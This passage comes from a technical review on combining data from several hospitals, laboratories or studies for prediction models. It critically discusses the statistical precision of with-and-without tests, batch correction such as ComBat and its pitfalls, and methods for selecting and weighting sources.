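The paper attributes both 0.855 and 0.826 to the "worst three" hospitals. This is a slip, because the three closest hospitals did best according to the previous sentence.

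The three enlarged training sets were the same size, so the gap of 0.029 between the closest and furthest hospitals can't be due to the number of patients. Similarity to hospital 199 may not explain it either. When Shen and colleagues ran the same experiment for hospital 443, the three closest hospitals were the same three as for hospital 199, and hospitals 73 and 252 were again among the furthest. The three closest hospitals may have had records that would help most hospitals, while hospital 73 had few deaths to learn from.

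For hospital 443, the closest three also did well with all three types of model. The furthest three slightly improved the LSTM, which fits the common view that neural networks gain more from extra data.

Adding data narrowed the accuracy gap between racial groups in some cases and widened it in others. At hospital 443, adding the closest three raised worst-group accuracy from 0.583 to 0.833 and narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups from 0.329 to 0.050. Adding the mixture instead widened the gap to 0.414. At hospital 199, adding the closest three widened the gap from 0.198 to 0.448 and lowered worst-group accuracy, even though AUROC rose. Small group sizes could explain these swings.

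### Can a distance score replace the test?

The distance score is an easy-to-compute substitute for the divergence in Shen and colleagues' lemma. To compute it, Shen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to distinguish a candidate hospital's records from the target's. The classifier estimates the probability that a record came from the candidate, and the score is the average of this probability over the candidate's records. With equal numbers of records from each hospital, a score near 0.5 means the classifier can't tell their records apart, and a score near 1 means it can do so easily.

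Across all pairs of hospitals, the score had a correlation of −0.30 with the change in AUROC when one hospital's data replaced the other's. Data from more distant hospitals gave worse results on average, but the score accounted for only 9% of the variation. The reported p-value of 0.0005 was calculated as if the 132 pairs were independent, although each hospital appears in 22 of them.

Adding data is different from replacing it. Fuentes, Xu and Chen (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Dataset Combination*, used the same twelve hospitals and compared the score with the change from adding a hospital. The correlation was −0.18 or −0.28, depending on how they fitted the classifier. They also built an encrypted version, which lets two hospitals compute the score without seeing each other's records and gave almost the same correlation.

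It is unclear whether a small sample is enough to compute the score. Shen and colleagues found that scores from 100 patients had a correlation of 0.97 with scores from 2,000, which suggests that a small sample is enough. But when Fuentes and colleagues used 300 records, the scores' correlation with the actual gain was only −0.06 or −0.10, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

The score can also fail to reflect model shift, even when the classifier's inputs include the labels. The correlation was −0.300 when Shen and colleagues included the labels and −0.301 when they left them out. Suppose a high blood reading is associated with a higher risk of death at one hospital and a lower risk at another, while the overall distribution of readings and the death rate are the same at both. A logistic regression that takes the reading and the outcome as separate inputs would give a score of 0.5,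 as it would if the hospitals did not differ.

Demographic summaries were even less informative. The share of Black patients ranged from 1% to 53% across the twelve hospitals, and the death rate among men ranged from 1.6% to 9.8%. Yet Shen and colleagues found no significant correlation between the change in AUROC and differences in age, sex, race or death rates. Race came closest, with a p-value of 0.05. In Fuentes and colleagues' data on adding hospitals, the correlations for sex, age and race were 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. A developer therefore can't safely choose a partner hospital just because its patients have similar demographics.

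### How much one comparison can show

An AUROC measured on 400 patients is imprecise because few of them die. The Hanley–McNeil formula estimates its standard error. For an AUROC of A, with m deaths and n survivors in the test set:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (mn)

At a death rate of 7%, 400 patients would include 28 deaths and 372 survivors. If A is 0.842, the standard error is 0.047, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.75 to 0.93. Most of this uncertainty comes from the small number of deaths. With ten times as many survivors, the standard error would still be 0.047.

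All the AUROCs in the hospital 199 table fall well inside that range, but this doesn't make the comparison useless. Two models tested on the same patients face the same easy and difficult cases, so their scores tend to rise and fall together from one test set to another. If both scores have the same standard error and the correlation between them is r, the standard error of their difference is:

SE(difference) = SE·√(2(1 − r))

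The standard error of the difference is 0.067 with separate test sets, where r is 0, and 0.021 with the same test set and an r of 0.9. Even the smaller standard error is larger than the drop of 0.016 at hospital 199.

Repeating the experiment helps further by averaging out random variation from the starting point and the split. But the repeats reuse the same patients, so five repeats give less information than five new groups of patients would. Shen and colleagues calculated their standard errors from the five repeats, which probably makes the results look more precise than they are.

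Suppose the test sets from all the repeats together covered 2,000 patients from hospital 199, with 140 deaths. At an r of 0.9, the standard error of a difference would be about 0.009. The drop of 0.016 from adding the furthest hospitals would be 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive at most. The gap of 0.029 between the closest and furthest hospitals would be about three standard errors. Under these favourable assumptions, the study gives fairly good evidence that the choice of hospitals mattered at hospital 199, and weaker evidence that adding the furthest ones did harm.

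Similar caution applies to the individual examples. With 132 possible additions and a standard error of 0.021, chance alone could produce a change of about 0.05 in at least one of them. The gain of 0.08 at hospital 243 is larger than that, but the loss of 0.01 at hospital 420 could easily be noise.

A developer can use the same formulas to plan a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 0.016 at the 5% significance level, the developer needs a standard error of about 0.006. With an r of 0.9, that takes about 5,500 test patients, 380 of whom died. A hospital with only 28 deaths in its test set can detect a drop of about 0.06, but it can't show that a source is harmless.

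Pairing also helps less when the new source changes the model a lot. In the mammography study, all three drops in AUROC were statistically significant in a paired test. The published p-values and margins of error imply an r of about 0.1 for one outside collection and 0.35 for the other, so pairing reduced the uncertainty little.

Those p-values are also too small, as Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues acknowledge, because the test treated the four images in each exam as independent. The test set contained only about 30 suspicious exams, or 120 images. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, the standard error of the original model's score is between 0.026, if the images are independent, and 0.053, if each exam counts once. All three comparisons also used the same original model and exams, so if that model happened to do well on those 30 exams, all three additions would look harmful.

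Testing on more patients leaves two other uncertainties. A different sample of training patients would have produced a different model, and a result from a few hospitals may not hold at others. Pike measured both when testing whether inputs on measurement timing helped a Boston model at eICU hospitals. The inputs raised log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, by 0.00106. Pike resampled whole hospitals at random and recalculated the difference each time, which gave an uncertainty range of −0.00087 to +0.00355. When Pike also refitted the model on 30 resampled versions of the training data, the range became about two and a half times as wide, from −0.00292 to +0.00807.

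The conclusion also depended on how Pike averaged the results. The inputs had no clear effect when every patient counted equally, but they raised log loss by 0.00341 when every hospital counted equally, with an uncertainty interval entirely above zero. A developer should choose which average to use before seeing the results.

### Repeating the test at other hospitals

A consistent result across many targets can be convincing even if each comparison is imprecise. Fuentes and colleagues used the distance score to choose partners for each of the twelve hospitals. Adding data from the closest hospital raised AUROC at ten of them, and adding data from the closest two or three raised it at all twelve. The median gain from adding three hospitals was 0.020. If gains and losses were equally likely and the hospitals were independent, the chance of all twelve improving would be 1 in 4,096. The hospitals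 are not fully independent, because they supplied each other's training data, but this is still good evidence that adding data from three similar hospitals usually helps a hospital with 1,500 training patients.

The study by Fuentes and colleagues is weaker evidence for the score itself. Choosing three partners by age, sex or race gave median gains of 0.014, 0.012 and 0.008, though each method failed to help at least one hospital. With so few local patients, most additions seem to help somewhat. At hospital 243, the score was a poor guide to which additions would help, and Fuentes and colleagues suggest that choosing at random might be better there. The study is an extension of the original one, not an independent check, because it uses data from the same hospitals and Irene Chen worked on both.

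Burkhart and colleagues made an independent comparison with far more local data, about 15,000 to 46,000 training patients at each health system. Pooling training data from all three systems barely changed LightGBM's scores, but it raised logistic regression's average AUROC by 0.010 to 0.013 at each system. At the University of Chicago, LightGBM's AUROC fell slightly, while its area under the precision–recall curve, which gives more weight to the share of flagged patients who are truly at risk, rose by 0.008. Both changes were within the margin of error.

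## Correcting for source differences instead of discarding data

A source that fails a with-and-without test may become useful after a correction. For example, if a laboratory's readings are all 0.5 too high, subtracting 0.5 fixes them without discarding any data.

### Subtracting an offset

Suppose two laboratories have measured the same ten samples. Laboratory B's values are 0.5 higher on average than laboratory A's, and the ten differences have a standard deviation of 0.3. A developer who wants predictions on A's scale subtracts 0.5 from all of B's values. The estimated offset has a standard error of 0.3/√10, or about 0.095, so the 95% confidence interval for the true offset runs from about 0.29 to 0.71.

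Any error in this estimate shifts all of B's corrected values by the same amount, so it won't average out as B supplies more data, but it may be small enough to tolerate. In the earlier example of estimating a hospital average from 50 readings, an offset of 0.5 would make pooling five or more source readings harmful. With a leftover error of about 0.095, pooling any number of source readings would help on average.

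Because both laboratories measured the same samples, the 0.5 comes only from differences in how they measured. If B's patients are also sicker than A's, their corrected values will still be higher, as they should be.

Subtracting one number works only if the offset is the same for every sample. The spread of the differences between laboratories helps check this. If repeat measurements within each laboratory have a standard deviation of 0.2, noise alone would give the differences a standard deviation of about 0.28, so an observed value of 0.3 is no cause for concern. The developer should also plot the differences against the readings. If the differences grow with the readings, the correction needs a slope as well as an offset.

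A constant correction can fail for kinases, a family of enzymes that use the molecule ATP. As with other substrates, more ATP makes competing compounds look weaker, but it has little effect on compounds that bind elsewhere. If five of ten shared compounds shift by 1.0 log unit and the other five don't shift, the average difference is again 0.5, but subtracting it leaves all ten compounds wrong by 0.5. *Toward Assay-Aware Bioactivity Model(er)s* (Schoenmaker, Sastrokarijo et al., 2025) suggests that differences in ATP concentration may be one reason why published kinase measurements disagree so much.

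In brain imaging, the shared samples are volunteers who travel from scanner to scanner. In *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) point out that this is expensive and that an old correction may stop working as equipment changes.

### How ComBat works

When sources have no samples in common, developers often estimate the offset from each source's own average. ComBat, a widely used method of this kind, came from gene expression research, which measures how active thousands of genes are in a tissue sample. According to Boston University's *‘Combatting’ Batch Effects When Combining Batches of Gene Expression Microarray Data*, earlier methods often needed more than 25 samples per batch, and most studies had far fewer.

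Zhang, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Alternative empirical Bayes models for adjusting for batch effects in genomic studies*, set out the model behind ComBat. For gene g in a sample from source i, the reading is:

Y = α_g + Xβ_g + γ_ig + δ_ig·ε

Here α_g is the gene's overall level, and Xβ_g is the effect of known characteristics of the sample, such as the patient's age. The source adds an offset γ_ig and multiplies the random variation ε by a scale factor δ_ig. ComBat estimates and removes both source effects in four steps:

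1. For each gene, it fits a regression and standardises the readings: Z = (Y − α_g − Xβ_g)/σ_g, where σ_g is the gene's standard deviation. This puts all the genes on one scale.
2. For each gene in each source, it calculates the mean and variance of Z. These are the first estimates of γ and δ².
3. It shrinks those estimates towards the values typical of the other genes in the same source.
4. It subtracts the shrunken offset γ*, divides by the shrunken scale factor δ*, and converts the result back to the original units: corrected Y = σ_g·(Z − γ*)/δ* + α_g + Xβ_g.

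Shrinkage matters because a gene can have an extreme average in a small source by chance. ComBat assumes that the offsets of a source's genes follow a bell curve, and it estimates the curve's mean m and variance τ² from the genes themselves. With n samples from the source, the shrunken offset is:

γ* = (n·τ²·γ + δ²·m) / (n·τ² + δ²)

Suppose m is 0.4, τ² is 0.1, δ² is 1, and the first estimate for one gene is 1.2. With five samples, ComBat would use an offset of 0.67, much closer to the typical gene's 0.4. With 50 samples it would use 1.07, because the larger sample makes the gene's own estimate more reliable. *AutoComBat* gives five samples per source as the minimum. ComBat also assumes that a source affects its features in similar ways. This is reasonable for thousands of genes measured on one chip, but less so for a hospital table that combines blood pressure, age and potassium.

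Zhang and colleagues added two variants of ComBat. The first corrects only the offset, which is better when the sources are likely to have a real difference in spread, as between identical cells in a dish and a varied group of patients. With standard ComBat, adding a new source changes the corrected values of all the old ones, so a model trained on them may need retraining. The second variant leaves a chosen reference source unchanged and adjusts the rest to match it. Neither variant helps if the sources' distributions differ in shape, such as when one is much more lopsided.

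### How correction can erase a difference or create one

ComBat can treat a difference in disease rates as a difference in measurement unless X includes the diagnosis. In an invented example, a marker is exactly 1 in sick patients and 0 in healthy ones, and both hospitals measure it perfectly. The correction subtracts each hospital's average, which is 0.8 at A and 0.2 at B.

| Hospital | Patients | Marker before correction | Marker after correction |
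| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 sick | 1 | 0.2 |
| A | 20 healthy | 0 | −0.8 |
| B | 20 sick | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 80 healthy | 0 | −0.2 |

The average gap between sick and healthy patients falls from 1 to 0.64. If hospital A had only sick patients and hospital B only healthy ones, the gap would disappear.

The same correction can create a false difference when there are three groups. Suppose the marker is 1 in patients with disease Y, and 0 both in healthy people and in patients with disease X. Hospital A has equal numbers of healthy people and patients with Y, so subtracting the hospital's average marker value changes the healthy people's values to −0.5. Hospital B has only patients with X, whose values stay at 0. The marker now appears to distinguish patients with X from healthy people.

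Researchers often respond by including the diagnosis in X, so that ComBat estimates source effects from patients with the same diagnosis. *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* (Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig, 2015) shows that this preserves the difference between sick and healthy people but makes it look more certain than it is. By the paper's formula, the 200 patients in the table give only as much information about the difference as 128 patients would if each hospital had equal numbers of sick and healthy people. A later analysis doesn't account for this loss if it treats the corrected data as coming from 200 ordinary patients, and collecting more patients in the same proportions doesn't fix the problem.

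The effect can be large. Nygaard and colleagues reanalysed an experiment comparing a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version, in which several batches contained only one of the two. After they ran ComBat with the treatment included in X, 2,011 genes appeared to respond differently to the two drugs. When they instead accounted for the batches within the statistical analysis, only 11 did.

Another problem is that correcting a new patient's data this way would require the diagnosis the model is supposed to predict. Nieto and colleagues tested the consequences with brain scans and intensive-care records. In one version of each task, they chose patients so that the label depended heavily on the site. In the other, every site had the same mix of labels. The table shows the average error in years for age prediction, where lower is better, and AUROC for the other tasks.

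| Task | Labels across sites | No correction | Correction ignoring labels | Correction using test labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | Different | 6.20 | 15.93 | 4.28 |
| Age | Same | 6.31 | 6.04 | 6.15 |
| Dementia or mild impairment | Different | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Dementia or mild impairment | Same | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Death from sepsis | Different | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Death from sepsis | Same | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

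When the mix of labels differed across sites, applying ComBat without the labels removed much of the information the models needed for prediction. The age model ended up predicting roughly the average age for everyone. Balancing the label rates across sites first avoids this damage, but in these tasks ComBat then made little difference.

The high scores in the rows with different labels are misleading, though, because the test patients had the same link between site and label. In the dementia task, one site supplied 100 patients and 10 controls, and the other supplied 10 patients and 100 controls. Ranking people by site alone would give an AUROC of 0.91, higher than any method in the table. In the age task, guessing the average age at each person's site would miss by only about 3.5 years. Some of the drop from 0.81 to 0.64 may therefore come from removing site as a shortcut for predicting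 the label.

This also makes it hard to judge *PrettYharmonize*, the remedy that Nieto and colleagues propose. It corrects each new case once for every possible label, predicts from each version, and uses a second model to combine the predictions. It needs no test labels. It scored 0.84 on the dementia task with different labels, still below what predicting from the site alone would achieve.

A simpler leak from the test set can occur when a developer corrects all the data before splitting off the test set. *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning*, which used brain scans from 36 sites, found that this made models look better than they were. In an ordinary test, the developer should estimate the correction from the training data and apply it to the test cases.

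### Correcting sources before merging them

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Batch normalization followed by merging is powerful for phenotype prediction*, tested ComBat under more favourable conditions. They simulated the abundance of 1,267 types of gut microbe in two training sources and a target, each with 50 sick and 50 healthy people. Ten of the microbe types were linked to disease. Because disease rates were equal, ComBat could not remove a difference in rates as if it were a source effect. They used the target as the reference and adjusted each training source to match it, which requires target inputs but no target labels.

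They simulated three kinds of difference between sources:

- **Different populations.** A classifier trained on one uncorrected source had an AUROC of about 0.56 on the target, and merging the two uncorrected sources didn't help. After correction, a single source gave as much as 0.96 when the disease had a strong effect on the microbes, but only 0.66 when the effect was weak.
- **Different measurements of the same population.** When one source read too high and the other too low, classifiers trained without correction did no better than guessing. Correcting and merging the sources gave about 0.85, close to the 0.88 they achieved without any measurement differences.
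- **Different disease processes.** Some of the microbes linked to disease in the training sources had no link to it in the target. With fewer than six of the ten in common, AUROC stayed below 0.57 whatever the method.

The last result shows that ComBat, like any correction of this kind, can align input distributions but can't repair model shift.

Gao and colleagues then used real data from six studies of colorectal cancer and six of tuberculosis, training on five studies and testing on the sixth for each disease. For colorectal cancer, correction raised the average AUROC of a model trained on one study from 0.63 to 0.65. Using all five training studies raised it by about 0.1, so most of the benefit came from having more studies. Correction helped more for tuberculosis, but the gains were smaller when the test study included only children or adolescents, in whom the disease can develop differently.

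Correction can also do serious harm on real data. In *A comparison of RNA-Seq data preprocessing pipelines for transcriptomic predictions*, Van, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on 6,295 samples from an American cancer collection to identify which of 14 tissues a sample came from. They scored it with F1, averaged across tissues and weighted by the number of samples in each. F1 is high only if the classifier finds most samples of a tissue and is usually right when it names that tissue. Their main correction method was limma, which estimates source effects by linear regression and, unlike ComBat, doesn't shrink them.

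The best combination of correction and other preprocessing raised F1 from 0.71 to 0.77 on 3,340 samples of healthy tissue from a single project. But correction alone lowered F1 from 0.80 to 0.57 on 876 samples from many separate studies.

The improvement was also uneven. F1 for the stomach and oesophagus rose from 0.04 to 0.59, while F1 for the pancreas fell from 0.78 to 0.01. In the training data, one laboratory had processed the stomach and oesophagus samples and another had processed everything else. The uncorrected classifier may therefore have learned to recognise stomach and oesophagus samples by the laboratory's protocol, which would not help it classify samples from other laboratories.

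Van and colleagues suggest two explanations for the failure on the 876 samples. The samples came from studies with different protocols, so a single correction may not have suited them all. The mix of tissues was also very uneven, with liver and pancreas making up 79% of these samples but about 16% of the training samples from the same six tissues. Much of the difference between the two averages was therefore biological, and subtracting it would remove real signal, as in the two-hospital example. Van and colleagues also tried training on only the six tissues in the test set. This didn't help, which is unsurprising because the proportions still differed.

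A developer should therefore test a correction as they would a new source, by comparing results with and without it. The score for each class matters too, because the overall gain on healthy tissue hid a near-total loss of performance on the pancreas.

### Giving the model the protocol as an input

A developer can also leave the values unchanged and add an input describing how each laboratory obtained them. The model can then learn, for example, that a compound's measured potency depends on the type of assay.

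Schoenmaker and colleagues used the free-text assay descriptions in ChEMBL, a database of drug-potency measurements. They converted each description into 768 numbers with BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text, and gave these numbers to a gradient-boosting model along with the compound's structure and the protein's sequence.

They first checked whether the assay descriptions explained any of the disagreement between measurements. Repeated measurements of the same compound and protein differed from their mean by an average of 0.83 log units. Within groups of assays with similar descriptions, the average difference was 0.66 log units.

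Adding the descriptions raised the models' average R², the share of the variation in potency that they explain, from 0.67 to 0.69. The only clear gains were for G protein-coupled receptors, a family of cell-membrane proteins that are common drug targets. R² for this family rose from 0.68 to 0.71 on a random test set, and from 0.60 to 0.65 on molecules whose core structures were absent from the training data. R² did not rise significantly for kinases or for a family of transport proteins. The kinase result is surprising, because grouping assays by description had reduced disagreement most for kinases, from 1.16 to 0.84 log units.

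Schoenmaker and colleagues' results depended on how they supplied the information. A simple record of which common words appeared in each description lowered average R² to 0.66, and multitask learning, with a separate output for each group of assays, did much worse.

The comparison is imperfect because the ordinary model predicted the median of all measurements for a compound and protein, while the model with descriptions predicted a separate median for each description. The descriptions also often name the receptor and the reference compound, so the model may have learned partly to recognise research projects, whose compounds tend to have similar potencies.

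This approach doesn't need shared samples, but it does need assay descriptions that include the conditions that change the result, and many descriptions omit them. The user must also describe the assay for which they want a prediction, and the training data must include similar assays. If no source used a high ATP concentration, the model can't learn how that affects the result.

### Training one model per source

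Another option is to train a separate model on each source and combine their predictions, for instance by averaging the probabilities. Each model is trained on only one source, so it can't use differences between sources as a shortcut. But each source then needs enough data to train a model by itself, including examples of every label, so this doesn't work for a source with only sick patients.

Valko, Pelikan and Hauskrecht (2008), in *Learning predictive models for combinations of heterogeneous proteomic data sources*, tested this on 106 blood samples from people with and without pancreatic cancer. Each sample had protein data from two technologies. One gave 30 measurements of chosen proteins, and the other, mass spectrometry, gave 1,554 peaks that reflect the masses of the molecules present. The table shows the share of test samples each model misclassified, averaged over 40 random splits.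 A random forest averages many decision trees.

| Data | Model | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 protein measurements | Random forest | 9.4% |
| 1,554 peaks | Support vector machine | 16.6% |
| Both, merged in one table | Random forest | 21.5% |
| Both, separate models | Third model combining their outputs | 8.8% |
| Peaks plus the random forest's output | Support vector machine | 8.5% |

Merging more than doubled the random forest's error. Combining models avoided this, but was only slightly better than using the 30 protein measurements alone, and the gain was small compared with the variation between splits. The number of peaks was probably a large part of the problem, because adding only the 50 most informative peaks to the protein measurements gave an error of 9.9%.

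This experiment added new measurements of the same people, whereas pooling hospitals adds new people. The studies by Gao and colleagues are closer to pooling hospitals. Merging the corrected data worked best for colorectal cancer, but combining separate models worked slightly better for tuberculosis, so a developer may have to try both.

A plain average of the models' predictions needs no labelled target data, but weighting each model by its performance on the target requires a labelled validation set. The models' probabilities may not be comparable, because a model trained where disease is common tends to predict a higher risk for everyone. Gao and colleagues therefore also tried averaging each patient's rank, which worked about as well as averaging probabilities once they had corrected the data. One of their weighting schemes gave zero weight to the model that did worst on the other training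 studies. This scheme performed slightly worse than those that kept every model, which suggests that even the weakest study contained useful information.

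## Selecting and weighting sources when there are many

A with-and-without test measures the effect of one source at a time. A developer with twenty candidate sources also has to decide which to combine and how much weight to give each.

### The weighted training objective

Training usually means finding the model parameters θ with the lowest total loss, where the loss ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is. With K sources, a developer can give each one a source weight wₖ:

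minimise over θ: Σ_target ℓ(θ; x, y) + Σₖ wₖ · Σ_source k ℓ(θ; x, y)

The target's own examples have a weight of 1. Setting wₖ to 0 removes source k, and setting every weight to 1 gives full pooling. The best weights may lie in between. In the earlier hospital average example, the source's best share of the estimate was 0.18, which means a weight of about 0.022 for each of its 500 readings.

Even if each weight can only be 0 or 1, K sources give 2ᴷ combinations to try. Ten sources give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. If each model took one minute to train, trying every combination of twenty sources would take about two years.

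A faster computer wouldn't solve the problem, because the false gain from picking the best score on a validation set grows with the number of options. In the earlier example, this gain was about 0.03 for ten useless sources. For all 1,024 combinations of those sources, it would be about 0.065 if the combinations' errors were independent, and somewhat less in practice because they overlap.

### Adding or removing one source at a time

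*Greedy addition* starts with the target data alone. The developer tries adding each source separately, keeps the one that improves the validation score most, and repeats this with the remaining sources until none improves the score. With twenty sources, this requires training at most 210 models, plus the initial one.

Greedy addition can miss sources that help only in combination. Suppose the hospital with 50 readings can add two sources of 500 readings each, one with readings that average 0.3 too high and the other 0.3 too low. Adding either source alone raises the expected squared error from 0.020 to 0.076, so the greedy method rejects both. Adding both together would cancel the offsets and reduce the error to 0.001.

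*Leave-one-source-out* scoring instead measures a source's value by how much the score on the target falls without it. The developer trains one model on all the sources, then retrains with each source left out in turn, so twenty sources require only 21 models. Leave-source-out cross-validation is a different method that tests each model on the source left out.

Leave-one-source-out scoring would capture the value of the two sources with opposite offsets, but it fails when sources are redundant. Suppose a model's AUROC is 0.80 without sources A and B, and 0.84 with either or both. Removing either source alone leaves the AUROC at 0.84, so each gets a value of zero, but removing both lowers it to 0.80. The safe procedure is to drop one source, retrain, and recalculate the other values before dropping another.

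The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, gives redundant sources some credit. It averages a source's contribution over every order in which the developer could add the sources. In the example there are two orders:

| Order | Gain when A is added | Gain when B is added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, then B | 0.04 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0.04 |
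| Average (Shapley value) | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In general, let v(S) be the score of a model trained on the target data and a set S of sources. The Shapley value of source k is:

φₖ = Σ_S [ |S|!·(K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] · [ v(S with k) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that doesn't contain k, and |S| is the number of sources in it. The values always add up to the total gain from using all the sources, which is 0.04 here.

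Calculating exact Shapley values requires training a model on every combination of sources. Developers can estimate the values from a random sample of orders, but 100 orders of twenty sources would still require training up to 2,000 models. The values also don't show which sources to keep. A and B each have a positive value, yet a hospital that has to pay for data should buy only one of them. The Shapley value is better suited to dividing credit or payment among sources than to choosing a training set.

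### Learning the weights

A developer can look for the weights that give the lowest error on a validation set from the target, instead of setting each weight to 0 or 1. With one source, this means training a model at perhaps ten different weights. With many sources, there are again too many combinations to try them all, and a search over many weights can fit the noise in a small validation set. Developers face a larger version of this problem when they set the mixture weights for a language model's training data.

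Zhang, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Sufficiency-Principled Transfer Learning via Model Averaging*, put weights on fitted models instead of on examples. They fit a linear regression to each source and rank the sources by how close their coefficients are to the target's. Then they fit one model to the target data alone, a second to the target and its closest source, a third to the target and its two closest sources, and so on. With ten sources, this gives eleven models, whereas fitting one for every possible combination of sources would give 1,024.

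The final coefficients are a weighted average of those models' coefficients. In the basic version of the method, the weights minimise the squared error on the target's training data plus a penalty that is smaller for models trained on more data. Without the penalty, the target-only model would have an unfair advantage, because it was fitted to the same labels used to judge it. Each source has to share only its coefficients and a matrix summarising its inputs, which is 156 numbers when there are 12 inputs.

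Ranking sources individually could still miss two that lie far from the target in opposite directions. The version that Zhang and colleagues recommend therefore also searches for distant models whose weighted combination comes close to the target.

They tested the methods on 2,165 rental listings from four districts of Beijing, predicting the logarithm of the monthly rent with each district in turn as the target. Over 500 random splits, pooling all the districts did worst. The recommended version had the lowest median error in every district except Chaoyang, where an earlier averaging method had a slightly lower median. Chaoyang supplied 1,241 of the listings, so it had the least need for outside data. The published comparison subtracts the best method's error from the others in each split, so it shows the ranking clearly but not how large the gains were relative to the total error.

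### Partial pooling

Lowering a source's weight treats all its information as less reliable. *Partial pooling* instead lets each source have its own coefficients but penalises them for differing from the target's. Kovačević, Cyffers and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics and Dataset Selection for Private Transfer Learning*, use this objective for linear regression:

minimise over b and hₖ: (1/n)·[ ‖y_T − X_T·b‖² + Σₖ wₖ·‖yₖ − Xₖ·(b + hₖ)‖² ] + λ·‖b‖² + Σₖ λₖ·‖hₖ‖²

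X contains the inputs, y contains the labels, and n is the total number of examples. The target's coefficients are b and source k's are b + hₖ, so hₖ is the model shift. If the penalty λₖ is very large, hₖ shrinks to zero and the source is fully pooled. If λₖ is zero, hₖ can absorb any difference, so the source has no effect on b. Setting wₖ to zero also removes the source.

If the noise, the target's coefficients and the shifts all follow bell curves, with the latter two centred on zero, the best settings are:

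wₖ = σ_T²/σₖ² and λₖ = σ_T²·p/(n·rₖ²)

Here σ² is the noise variance, p is the number of inputs, and rₖ² is the expected squared size of the model shift. A noisy source should get a lower weight, while a source with a large shift should get a weaker penalty so that its coefficients can differ more from the target's.

In the hospital example, the source's noise is the same as the target's, so its weight is 1. If r² equals the squared offset of 0.09 and there is no penalty on b, partial pooling gives the source the same 0.18 share of the estimate as before. Even an unlimited number of source readings would be worth only about 11.1 (s²/r²) of the hospital's own readings, because collecting more source data doesn't help measure how far the source is from the target.

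As with the offset in the hospital example, the main difficulty is estimating rₖ² from limited data, and underestimating it is the costlier mistake.

### Deciding how much to borrow

A linear model makes it possible to estimate the effect of a source without training a separate model for every option. Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Petetin (2026), in *When to Transfer*, use this to choose both which sources to borrow from and how many examples to take. Their method works in rounds:

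1. It takes a candidate batch of examples from each source.
2. For each batch, it estimates how much borrowing would reduce the squared error on the target. The formula has the same parts as the averaging example, with lower variance on one side and bias from model shift on the other.
3. It subtracts a margin for uncertainty, equal to α times the estimate's standard error.
4. It adds the batch with the highest result and repeats, stopping when no result is positive.

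The method assumes a linear relation with constant noise variance in each dataset. It uses a small validation set from the target, typically about 50 examples, and applies to ridge regression and a related classifier.

Cherkaoui and colleagues also derive a stricter test that limits the chance of accepting a harmful source to a chosen level δ. With δ at 5%, the margin would be about 4.4 standard errors. They consider this too cautious for practical use. In all their experiments they set α to 0.01, which makes the margin one hundredth of a standard error, so the guarantee doesn't cover the version they tested.

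That version still did well on simulated data with 50 inputs. It greatly reduced the error for small target samples when the source was close to the target. When the source was too different, the version stopped using it and matched the target-only model.

Results on real data were weaker. The team split each of two datasets, Email and Boston, into a source and a target by grouping similar records. Most methods performed about equally on Email. On Boston, the selective methods generally avoided the harm that full pooling caused but performed similarly to the target-only model. The abstract describes consistent gains on both synthetic and real data, but the discussion of these two datasets makes a weaker claim and attributes the limited improvement to nonlinear relationships. The real-data evidence mainly supports using the method to avoid the harm from pooling.

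### Joining or separating datasets

A hospital group that wants good predictions at every site, rather than at a single target site, has to decide which sites should share a model. *Collaborative Prediction* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this choice for two datasets at a time. It compares the total error across both datasets when each has its own model with the total error when they share one.

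For linear regression, joining two datasets helps exactly when a measure of the squared distance between their coefficients is less than a constant times the noise variance. The constant depends on the sizes of the datasets and the distribution of their inputs. The rule for the hospital average, d² < s²(1/n_T + 1/n_S), has the same form.

The true coefficients and noise are unknown, so Kim and colleagues add margins for the error in estimating them. The resulting test has a high-probability guarantee if the relation is linear and both datasets have bell-shaped noise with the same variance, but it also requires knowing how the inputs are distributed. Their practical version avoids this requirement by splitting the data repeatedly and choosing the margin that gives the most correct decisions on the held-out parts, but it loses the guarantee. When there are more than two datasets, this version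 joins them greedily, one at a time.

They tested the practical version on simulated pairs of datasets with 50 examples and 10 inputs each. The alternative was to compare the losses of the joint and separate models on the available sample.

| Difference in each coefficient | Right decision | Test correct | Simple comparison correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Join | 82.7% | 17.3% |
| 0.1 | Join | 79.4% | 20.5% |
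| 0.3 | Separate | 73.1% | 80.5% |

The simple comparison favored separate models about four times in five, even when the two datasets had identical coefficients. The test was much more balanced but was still wrong in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases.

On four real datasets, the method lowered the estimated error by 17.5% to 99.7% compared with training a separate model on each part. The smallest reduction, 17.5%, was for Walmart's weekly sales, divided into holiday and ordinary weeks. The error fell by 34.5% for bike rentals divided by weather and by 29.1% for garment workers' productivity divided by day.

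The 99.7% reduction was for online orders divided by product, where the error fell from 414 million to 1.25 million. A drop this large suggests that some of the separate models were close to useless, perhaps because they had too few examples for their inputs. If so, almost any joining of the parts might have helped. The published results don't compare the method with pooling every part, so they support sharing data but provide little evidence on whether carefully choosing which parts to join was better than sharing everything.

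A developer with a single target should check the error on that target separately. The test adds up the errors on both datasets, so it can recommend joining them when the error rises on one dataset and falls by more on the other.

### Predicting the benefit before buying the data

All of these methods need data from each source, or at least a model fitted to it. A hospital deciding whether to buy records may have access only to published summaries. For such cases, Kovačević and colleagues derived a formula that predicts the error of their partial-pooling model before training.

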